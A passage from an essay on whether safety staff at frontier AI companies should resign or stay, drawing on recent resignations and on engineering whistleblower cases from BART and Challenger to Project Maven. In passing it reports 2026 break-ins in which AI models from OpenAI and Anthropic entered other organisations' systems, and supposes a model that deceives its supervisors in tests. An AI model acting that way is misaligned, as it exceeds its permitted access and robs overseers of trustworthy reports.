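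### Reasons to leave

Three days later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave, as Coxon had. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio wrote that he was not judging those who stay, and conceded that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of an effort "that may be pushing humanity towards the brink".

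Bengio thinks safety teams are not slowing the AI race enough, partly because their work can conflict with their company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that the United States must beat China, and each company's belief that it must beat its rivals, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time either.

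He also admits that for years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm. Employees of frontier AI companies have similar reasons to overrate the good they do by staying, since they have interesting work, high pay and colleagues they like. This doesn't show that any of them is wrong to stay, but it is a reason to check the case for staying more carefully than they would check an inconvenient conclusion.

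Bengio stands to benefit if researchers accept his request, because his letter is partly a recruitment notice for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. A safety researcher who agrees with him can therefore continue her research elsewhere, which makes his request easier to accept.

The simplest reason to leave is that an employee's work may bring the danger closer. One person's effect is usually small. Suppose 200 equally productive researchers are starting a two-year project, and the company takes four months to replace anyone who leaves with someone 90 percent as productive. If one researcher resigned at the start, the company would lose six researcher-months of work out of 4,800, which would delay the project by about a day. If 40 resigned together, the delay by the same calculation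 would be about five weeks, and the real delay would probably be longer because the company could not hire 40 good replacements so quickly.

A researcher who resigns alone usually can't claim to have slowed the AI race, but she has stopped taking part in it, which is what matters on the complicity theory.

Staff also lend a company their reputations. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's "broken" culture rather than a missing rule, and also described the culture that way to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

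Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable, according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted OpenAI to be as rigorous as a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

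A safety report reassures people partly because they trust whoever wrote it. If Robinson had kept writing these reports after he stopped believing that OpenAI was careful enough, he would have been vouching for launches he distrusted. But people take his criticism of OpenAI's culture seriously largely because he stayed so long.

An employee may also be more useful to the public outside the company. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts that politicians will restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to report more incidents and near-misses, and to let independent assessors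 check whether they meet minimum standards.

Benton avoided much of the waste that resigning usually causes, because he took his knowledge of the industry to an organisation that needs it. If companies give outside evaluators the access that Amodei promised, people who make the same move will also see more of what happens inside than they otherwise would.

### Reasons to stay

Much safety work has to be done inside AI companies, because the models that most worry insiders are unreleased and outsiders can't study them without the company's permission. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Someone at the company had to run those tests and report a result it would not have wanted. If everyone willing to do that had followed Bengio's advice, the model might have been released.

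Bengio could answer that the public should not depend on a company's own staff for this, and he would be right. But until outsiders have the access and authority to do the job, a resignation leaves one fewer careful person doing it.

Many safety staff fear that someone worse would replace them. Benton says many of those he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they and their companies stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. This fear is a much better reason to stay in some jobs than in others. A replacement who is almost as good at pretraining will build almost the same model. But a replacement on a safety team who writes equally good code may approve a test that her predecessor would have rejected, which could matter a great deal.

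In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, described what he would do if he ran an AI company, speaking only for himself. If the company had a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of building it. In less clear cases, he would ask what stopping could achieve, since governments and rivals might take the company's announcement seriously or might laugh and carry on.

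An employee who asks herself whether it is time to resign can nearly always answer "not yet", which is Hirschman's trap. She could guard against it by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as a second skipped test or an order to hide a result, and giving the list to a friend outside the industry.

Staff who stay can also persuade people. Nolan observes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Nobody could dismiss Hubinger as a disgruntled former employee. His and Marks's public agreement also weakens the argument that people must leave to speak freely, at least at Anthropic and for opinions that the chief executive largely shares. The company might be much less tolerant of an employee who wanted to reveal a damaging fact.

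Staff can also speak jointly. More than 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Coxon and Amodei both signed what is apparently the same appeal. The letter showed that many people at several companies shared the worry. But if a chief executive was happy to sign it, it probably didn't demand much that he was unwilling to do.

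Employees who stay can also tell the public anonymously what is happening now. In November, Mills's sources told her that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives did not understand how severe the risks were. Coxon could not have supplied this news, because he had left in September. However, not all of Mills's sources worked at the two companies, and readers cannot tell how senior or well informed any of them were.

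All these arguments assume that the employee will use her position, but many employees don't. Before he left, Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues and found that they broadly agreed about the danger. In an interview carried by The Bhutanese, he described "this atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. In Hirschman's terms, they have chosen neither exit nor voice. Hirschman also warned that an organisation can tame its critics by treating them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expects and nobody acts on. A safety team that always raises concerns and never delays a launch may be in that position.

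Coxon aimed his main call to action at fellow researchers, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). He asked them whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", but he did not tell them to quit. A researcher who stays and calls for different conditions has done what Coxon asked, though not what Bengio asked.

### Rotblat and Parnas

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, so he left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

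In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled why others stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers.

His departure did not slow the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later. It did not warn anyone either, because security officials suspected him of spying and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. But physicists who stayed and pressed for change had no more success. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused publicly stated terms of surrender, but Truman apparently never saw the petition.

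Rotblat's influence came later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. He could probably have done this even if he had stayed until the end of the war, as several other founders of the disarmament movement did. But leaving gave him unusual moral authority, and he had 60 years to use it. AI employees who expect a catastrophe within a decade cannot count on having that long.

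David Parnas's resignation was closer to a warning. In 1985 Parnas, an expert on software engineering, joined a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The panel paid him $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks, sent the government eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software, and then published them. For example, the system would have to work in its first real attack, and no one could test it under realistic conditions beforehand.

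The panel was neither Parnas's main job nor his livelihood, so he could resign more easily than most AI employees. His essays were also easier to judge than a personal verdict on a company, because other computer scientists could check each argument, and many joined the debate. The panel continued without him and reported that the software was feasible if the system was less centralised. It had lost its strongest critic, which is the kind of loss Hirschman described. The government continued to fund the programme until 1993. It never built the shield, but the end of the Cold War and the enormous expense contributed more to that outcome than Parnas did.

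Parnas is a better model than Rotblat for an employee who wants her resignation to serve as a warning, because he gave reasons that strangers could examine, while Rotblat left the work and kept quiet.

### What has changed since September

The next person to resign can't expect an audience like Coxon's, which was far larger than anyone's before him. By 13 September his thread had 169 million views, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same thing, and thinks the reach and the political setting were new. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards, had left Anthropic only seven months earlier with a public letter saying that the world was in danger. Coxon's timing helped, because he left in the autumn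 after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks also attribute part of the surge in attention to the chief executives who called for a slowdown days later.

The effect on legislation is harder to find. The day after the posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But within a week President Trump rejected the idea of pacing AI, saying it would help China, and called the premise a "sick conspiracy". New York's councillors could give Coxon a hearing, but a city has little power over how companies train models.

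Companies have changed their conduct somewhat. Hours after Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By November OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. These are real concessions, and admitting evaluators could be the most important if they can publish what they find.

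Neither company stopped developing models, however. Both paused some training while they investigated the summer's break-ins, but OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the employees' letter, it had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. In November, Mills's sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

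It is hard to tell how much of the new caution came from people who left and how much from people who stayed. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, but also about six weeks after the employees' letter and soon after the break-ins. He may have started writing it before Coxon left. Coxon himself thought the attack on the AI company Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more viable, so the accidents may have contributed more to the new caution than either resignations or pressure from inside.

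The resignations with the largest effect on the industry came in 2021, when a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. In Hirschman's account, members who leave for a competitor can push the old organisation to improve. Anthropic may have pushed others to take safety more seriously, and it has given worried researchers somewhere else to work. It has also given OpenAI a strong rival, and people at each company cite fear of the other as one reason for not slowing down. An employee who resigns from one frontier AI company to join another should be fairly sure that the second is safer, and that her work there won't simply speed up the race.

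### Which employees should leave

The case for leaving is strongest for people in jobs like Coxon's. A pretraining researcher who thinks the work is reckless adds directly to what she fears, and she can't say she stays to do safety work. She may still stay for a while to organise colleagues or press executives for change, but if she isn't doing either, she has little reason to remain except that she likes or needs the job.

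Safety staff have a better reason to stay, provided they can point to decisions they have changed or warnings they have been free to give. If a researcher has raised serious concerns for a year and can't name a test, delay or safeguard that resulted, she is probably lending the company more credibility than it deserves.

In the skipped-test example, the engineer should not resign yet, because she can go to the board, and then to a regulator, while still employed. If she left quietly, her replacement might never notice the gap in the log. She would have a strong reason to resign if the company kept asking her to prepare reports she knew were misleading and gave her no other work.

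Employees who stay to press for change also have limited time. Executives listen to researchers partly because they need them, but both companies are trying to automate AI research. If the companies succeed, a threat to resign will worry executives much less.

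## Whether warnings prevent disasters: the record of engineering cases

Whether an employee leaves or stays, her warning protects the public only if somebody acts on it. Frontier AI is too new for us to know how often people do. But engineers have been warning their employers about trains, aircraft and buildings for decades, and inquiries and lawsuits have made many of the records public. In five well-known American cases, an insider saw the danger before the worst happened, but only one of them got the problem fixed in time.

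### BART's train control, 1972

Bay Area Rapid Transit is a rail system around San Francisco that was meant to run its trains automatically. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* (1973) reconstructs how three employees raised concerns about the system, using more than 40 letters, memos, articles and reports. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, spent ten months with the contractor that was building the control system and came to doubt that it would work. From 1969 he wrote his superiors five memos, and in one he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours. They made no significant response. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, also sent memos, and his managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, who monitored the installation of the equipment, also wrote memos, with no more success.

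Late in 1971 the three engineers went to Daniel Helix, one of BART's 12 directors. According to Friedlander's *Case three engineers vs BART*, Hjortsvang said this was a last attempt to get management's attention, and that he thought the worst thing Helix could do was go public. Helix told the press. In February 1972 the board heard a consultant present the engineers' criticisms and the contractors respond, then voted ten to two to back management. BART's managers then worked out who had talked to Helix and fired all three in early March.

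Bruder had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help, and in June the society sent the state senate a critical report on BART. On 2 October, three weeks after the first passengers boarded, the control system failed and a train ran through the Fremont station, injuring several people. The state legislature's investigation, which started from the society's report, broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns, as did a panel of distinguished engineers. BART spent millions more on the system, and Unger later judged its service very good.

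The three engineers sued for $885,000. IEEE urged the court to rule that an engineer's contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, but the court never ruled on this because the engineers settled for a reported $75,000. They needed the money, and they had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. Their warning did not prevent the Fremont accident, but it probably helped get the system repaired, though the accident must have helped too.

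### The DC-10's cargo door, 1972–1974

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold partly collapsed the cabin floor and damaged the control cables running through it. The pilots managed to land, and all 67 people on board survived.

Fifteen days later Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor for the door, wrote a memo to his boss. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), he dismissed the repairs by the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, as "Bandaid fixes". He also argued that even a perfect door would leave the floor vulnerable to a bomb or a mid-air collision, and he wanted Convair to raise the matter with McDonnell Douglas. He expected cargo doors to come open within the next 20 years, and MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* (2026) quotes his warning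 that this would "usually result in the loss of the airplane".

Convair's managers did not pass the warning on. *Design News* says they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problems. Fielder, in *DC-10 Case*, adds a financial reason. Convair's contract required it to object at the design stage or pay for any changes needed later, and by 1972 finished aircraft were leaving the factory.

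McDonnell Douglas and the government both knew about the problem with the DC-10's cargo door. A door had blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. In July 1972 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, formally warned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) asked for a door that could not appear locked when it wasn't, and for protection of the floor. The FAA acknowledges that it had drafted an emergency order on the door but never issued it. McDonnell Douglas had offered to send service bulletins instead, which airlines had no legal duty to follow. Fielder points out that the FAA had to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe, and that a public order would have helped McDonnell Douglas's rival, Lockheed.

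On 3 March 1974 the same type of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas had recorded that it fitted a support plate to stop anyone forcing the door into a position where it looked locked but wasn't, but investigators found no plate.

The FAA ordered repairs within four days. An NTSB letter lists the service bulletins that airlines now had to follow, and McDonnell Douglas had published all of them by early July 1972.

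It is less clear that making the door modifications compulsory in 1972 would have saved the aircraft. The French inquiry criticised the FAA for not requiring them, but the FAA doubts that an order would have helped, because the records already showed the plate as installed. This is a fair point about the plate, but it does not apply to Applegate's other concern, since vents in the floor might have saved the aircraft even after the door came off.

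Applegate never took his concerns outside the company, as far as is publicly known. His memo came to light in the lawsuits after the crash, and he avoided commenting on it in public.

### The Challenger launch, 1985–1986

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch until then, and hot gas got past one of the main seals. In July Roger Boisjoly, who had examined the damage for the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, wrote to its vice president of engineering that a similar failure in another joint could mean "loss of human life". The company set up a team to fix the seals but gave it little support. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager there, opened a report with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem,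 but he told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had not said so "to the right people".

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at the next morning's launch. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the vice president of engineering to put on his "management hat", and four executives approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing its crew of seven.

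NASA had asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concern. He replied that he couldn't, because he had no more data than he had already shown, according to his account in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*. One NASA objection was that seals had also leaked on a warm day. But the managers were comparing only the flights with damaged seals. The commission looked at all the flights and found damage on all four that had launched at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

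(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This would not have told anyone how likely the seals were to fail at 26 degrees, but it would have been much harder to dismiss than photographs of soot. The engineers had a few hours to prepare their charts, and nobody made this one.

The warning also stopped too low in the hierarchy, because Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects office at one NASA centre, decided not to pass it on to his superiors. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. He may have been speaking with hindsight, but the commission also thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

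Boisjoly stresses in *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* that every engineer who opposed the launch kept to the normal chain of command. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Thiokol sidelined him after he testified, and he went on sick leave that July and never returned.

### The Citicorp tower, 1978

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer for Citicorp's new 59-storey tower in Manhattan, which stands on columns under the middle of each side instead of the corners. In 1978, after a student asked about the design, he calculated that wind striking the building at its corners would put 40 percent more strain on some of the steel braces. He had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had meant them to weld. He estimated that about once every 16 years, New York would have a storm strong enough to bring the tower down if a power cut disabled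 the device that steadied it.

LeMessurier said he had considered staying silent, and even suicide. Instead he told the architect, the insurers and then the bank's top executives, and proposed welding steel plates over the joints. The executives agreed almost at once. City officials approved the work and made evacuation plans, and welders worked at night for about two months. A hurricane approached in September but turned out to sea.

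LeMessurier's insurers paid the bank $2 million, which did not cover the repairs, and his reputation survived. The public heard only that the building was getting minor strengthening, and people who lived and worked nearby spent weeks at a risk they knew nothing about. The public learned the truth in 1995 from Joe Morgenstern's article in The New Yorker.

Researchers at NIST recalculated the wind loads in 2019 and concluded that corner winds were less of a threat than LeMessurier had thought. He was right to act on the best calculation he had, but the case usually cited as a disaster averted may have been partly a false alarm.

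### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2015–2019

Boeing gave its 737 MAX a software system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A US House committee published internal messages in which a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable if that sensor failed. Boeing kept the design. In a simulator, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who knew this were authorised by the FAA to act on its behalf, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the test.

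In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme about exhausted workers and late parts, and recommended stopping production until the factory recovered. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Boeing continued production, and Pierson retired early that August. In October a new MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Pierson then wrote to Boeing's chief executive and later to its board. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

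After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and Boeing then made MCAS compare readings from two sensors. Pierson testified to Congress in December 2019. By then, according to Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, congressional committees and federal agencies were calling for whistleblowers to come forward.

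Investigators mainly blamed MCAS, along with problems in maintenance and pilot training, and not the factory conditions that Pierson had described. He has argued that those conditions were connected to the crashes. Stopping the production line might not have prevented either crash, and the engineer who had asked the right question about MCAS did not press it in public.

### Why Citicorp acted and the others did not

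| Case | Internal or public warning | Before or after harm | Harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Internal, until a director told the press | Before | No, though repairs followed |
| DC-10 | Internal | After a near-disaster, before the fatal crash | No |
| Challenger | Internal | Before | No |
| Citicorp | To the owner and the city, but not the public | Before | Probably, if the danger was real |
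| 737 MAX | Internal at first, public after both crashes | Both | No |

Internal warnings failed in four of the five cases, but this doesn't show that public warnings would have worked. Only BART's critics reached the press before anyone was hurt, and the directors still sided with management. The public didn't learn what insiders at Thiokol and Boeing had known until after people had died, when it could protect only later crews and passengers.

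LeMessurier had more authority than the others. Nobody at the bank knew more about the tower's steel than he did, and he took the problem to people who could order the repair and pay for it. They also had good reason to listen, since they owned the building and their staff worked in it. Convair's managers had a reason to keep quiet, because whoever raised the defect might have to pay for the fix.

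He also brought a remedy. A warning without one is easier to put off, as the BART engineers found when they complained about how BART was managing a whole project. But a remedy is not enough to prevent a disaster. NASA needed only to wait for a warmer day, and McDonnell Douglas had published its door repairs 20 months before the Paris crash.

The Challenger and DC-10 warnings failed for different reasons. The officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch never heard the objections, so a telephone call to one of them would have been more useful than a newspaper story. This is a problem for De George's third condition, because an employee who exhausts the internal channels in order may spend her time on the people least able to help. With the DC-10, the regulator already knew about the door and had chosen a weak response, so another private memo would probably have changed little.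 Publicity might have changed more, since the arrangement between the FAA and McDonnell Douglas worked partly because few people outside the industry were paying attention. An employee should therefore try to find out whether the people in charge are unaware of the danger or have decided to accept it.

### The cases nobody hears about

These five cases are a biased sample. They are famous because people died or nearly did, and because somebody later published the documents. Suppose engineers give 100 serious warnings, managers quietly fix the problem in 90 cases, and five of the other ten end in disaster. Readers of a textbook that covered only the five disasters would think internal warnings never work, even though 90 of the 100 did. The Citicorp repair stayed secret for 17 years, and engineers have presumably prevented other accidents that nobody has written about.

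Interviews with whistleblowers have the same problem, because someone whose manager fixes the issue the same week is rarely interviewed. *The Whistle-Blower's Dilemma* (Kumagai, 2004) quotes the researcher Brian Martin, who had interviewed hundreds of whistleblowers and found hardly any who had both changed the situation and escaped reprisals.

The sample also leaves out false alarms, because few people write case studies of engineers who delayed a launch over a seal that would have held. Boisjoly's evidence also looks clearer in hindsight than it did the night before the Challenger launch.

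Some warnings work so slowly that they don't count as either successes or failures. Kumagai describes the case of Salvador Castro, an engineer who found a dangerous flaw in an infant incubator. His employer fired him after he threatened to tell the regulator. Four years later, the regulator forced the company to recall the incubators and correct the flaw.

So the famous cases are good evidence of how warnings fail, but they cannot show how often they do.

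### Which AI warnings resemble the old ones

Boisjoly and Applegate were each worried about a particular part. They had physical evidence or test results, and a client or regulator had the power to stop the launch or ground the aircraft. Some warnings at frontier AI companies are like this. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak security described a fairly specific problem to people who could have fixed it. As at Thiokol, the harm followed within months. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests looks more like the Citicorp case. Someone had test results, the executives could act on them, and the obvious remedy was not to release the model.

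The skipped-test example also resembles the old cases. The Online Ethics Center describes a similar case from the 1960s, in which Kermit Vandivier, a former employee of B. F. Goodrich, accused the company's staff of falsifying a test report on brakes for a military aircraft. The brakes had failed in flight tests in June 1968, and a Senate hearing followed the next year. The missing plate on the Turkish DC-10 is an even closer parallel. The records listed the work as done, so nobody had a reason to check. An employee who knew that the plate was missing could have given a warning that was easy to verify and act on.

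The engineer in the example knows something of this kind, but she has no evidence like the soot Boisjoly found to suggest that the final version is dangerous. She cannot tell whether the board has accepted the gap or has never heard of it. Her manager said that "leadership" decided, but the board may still not know, just as the launch director never heard Thiokol's objections although several NASA managers did.

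Coxon's warning is harder to check than Boisjoly's. He did not identify a defect in a particular model, and no single test would show whether he is right. Boisjoly could compare 24 earlier flights, but nobody has a record of earlier superintelligent systems. Nor can any single company or regulator impose worldwide the remedies Coxon favours. Challenger therefore doesn't prove such warnings right, but the lack of the kind of evidence a faulty seal provides isn't enough reason to dismiss them.

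Many AI concerns fall somewhere between these two. David Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", a complaint similar to Pierson's about Boeing's factory and Hjortsvang's about BART's supervision of its contractors. Such problems are hard to prove from inside and have no simple fix. At BART, an investigation by outside experts helped. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to outside evaluators could serve the same purpose, although experts agree much less about what makes an AI model safe than about what makes a train stop.

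A safety researcher may also have strong evidence of a danger but no remedy. Suppose she finds in tests that a model deceives its supervisors. The company can withhold that model, but if nobody knows how to remove the deception, the next one may have the same fault. Boisjoly could recommend delaying the Challenger launch until a warmer day, but the researcher has no similar fix to recommend. Her warning can still give the company more time, provided that it uses that time to look for a solution and its rivals do not simply carry on.

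The break-ins of 2026 somewhat resemble the Windsor accident, since both showed how a system could fail before the failure killed anyone. After Windsor, the manufacturer promised repairs, the regulator trusted it to make them, and at least one aircraft left the factory without them. AI companies have also responded to their near-disaster largely with voluntary measures. An employee who discovers that her company has announced a safeguard but not put it in place knows the kind of fact that nobody reported about the Turkish aircraft.

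## Whether refusing work changes what a company builds: Project Maven and later protests

The engineers who warned about BART, the DC-10 and Challenger all needed somebody else to act, but an employee who refuses an assignment can withhold her own work without anyone's help. Unlike a whistleblower, she also doesn't have to reveal anything secret or convince a stranger that she is right.

One refusal rarely stops a project. The effect of refusing depends mostly on how many people refuse and how hard they are to replace. Suppose a task needs six engineers and the company has ten who can do it. The first four refusals are an inconvenience, but the fifth stops the task until the company hires or trains someone else.

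### Norbert Wiener's missile paper

Soon after the Second World War, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the US government during the war. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic published his refusal as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it, and he did not want to do the same with missiles.

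Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper from the government with enough effort, so he could "only protest *pro forma*". But the request gave him a chance to raise the moral question, and he drew other scientists' attention to his letter so that they could decide what they would do in his position. He also said he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Strand recounts in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that Wiener cancelled a talk that January at a conference on calculating machines because the military was paying for it.

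In *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Wiener knew that withholding the old paper would achieve little. His promise about future work could have mattered more, because nobody can obtain a paper that was never written. As a professor who owed the aircraft company nothing, he could also refuse more safely than most employees can.

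### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to automatically detect and track people and objects in drone video. Google agreed that September to supply AI tools for it under an 18-month contract, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, a very small sum for Google, but the company hoped to win much larger government contracts.

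Many staff first heard about Maven in early 2018, when colleagues discussed it on an internal mailing list. Gizmodo broke the story in March. Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (Fortune, 2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting.

Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). They warned that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent. They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and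 Amazon were doing similar work, arguing that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018).

A Google spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the contract, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. But signatures rose from about 3,100 in early April to more than 4,000 by June, so the explanation evidently did not satisfy everyone. At least a dozen employees resigned.

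Few of these people refused an assignment. Most of the signers did not work on Maven, so they had no assignment to refuse, and others resigned instead. The clearest refusal came from nine engineers in the cloud division. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that they had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, and that a senior executive then postponed it. Their refusal apparently delayed the feature without a petition or a newspaper story.

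On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would finish the contract, which ran until March 2019, but "there will be no follow-on to Maven". According to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. She also said Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Her explanation is good evidence that the protests changed the decision, although bad publicity outside the company also contributed.

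A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene (2018) confirmed in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company would not pursue certain government contracts as a result. In October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

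The pledge was narrower than the policy the employees had asked for. Google had described Maven as non-offensive, so by that description the pledge might not have ruled it out.

### What happened to Maven and the pledge

The Pentagon found other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most important and won a five-year, $480 million contract in May 2024 for the Maven Smart System, the software commanders use to work with the data. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the system become a permanent programme with its own budget line, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told Tech Policy Press that every US combatant command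 now uses the system.

Maven's role in killing has also become much more direct. In 2018 Google said that its software flagged images for review. The Washington Post reported that by 2026 Maven was using Anthropic's model Claude to help suggest and prioritise targets in the US war against Iran.

Google's departure may have delayed Maven, but nobody has shown by how much, and the programme was clearly able to grow without Google. Some critics thought leaving would do harm. The Star's opinion piece *Google’s decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018) called the decision a defeat for efforts to limit civilian casualties, because better image analysis could make drone strikes more accurate. That is possible, but more accurate targeting can also make it easier to carry out many more strikes, and total civilian deaths depend on both the accuracy and the number of strikes.

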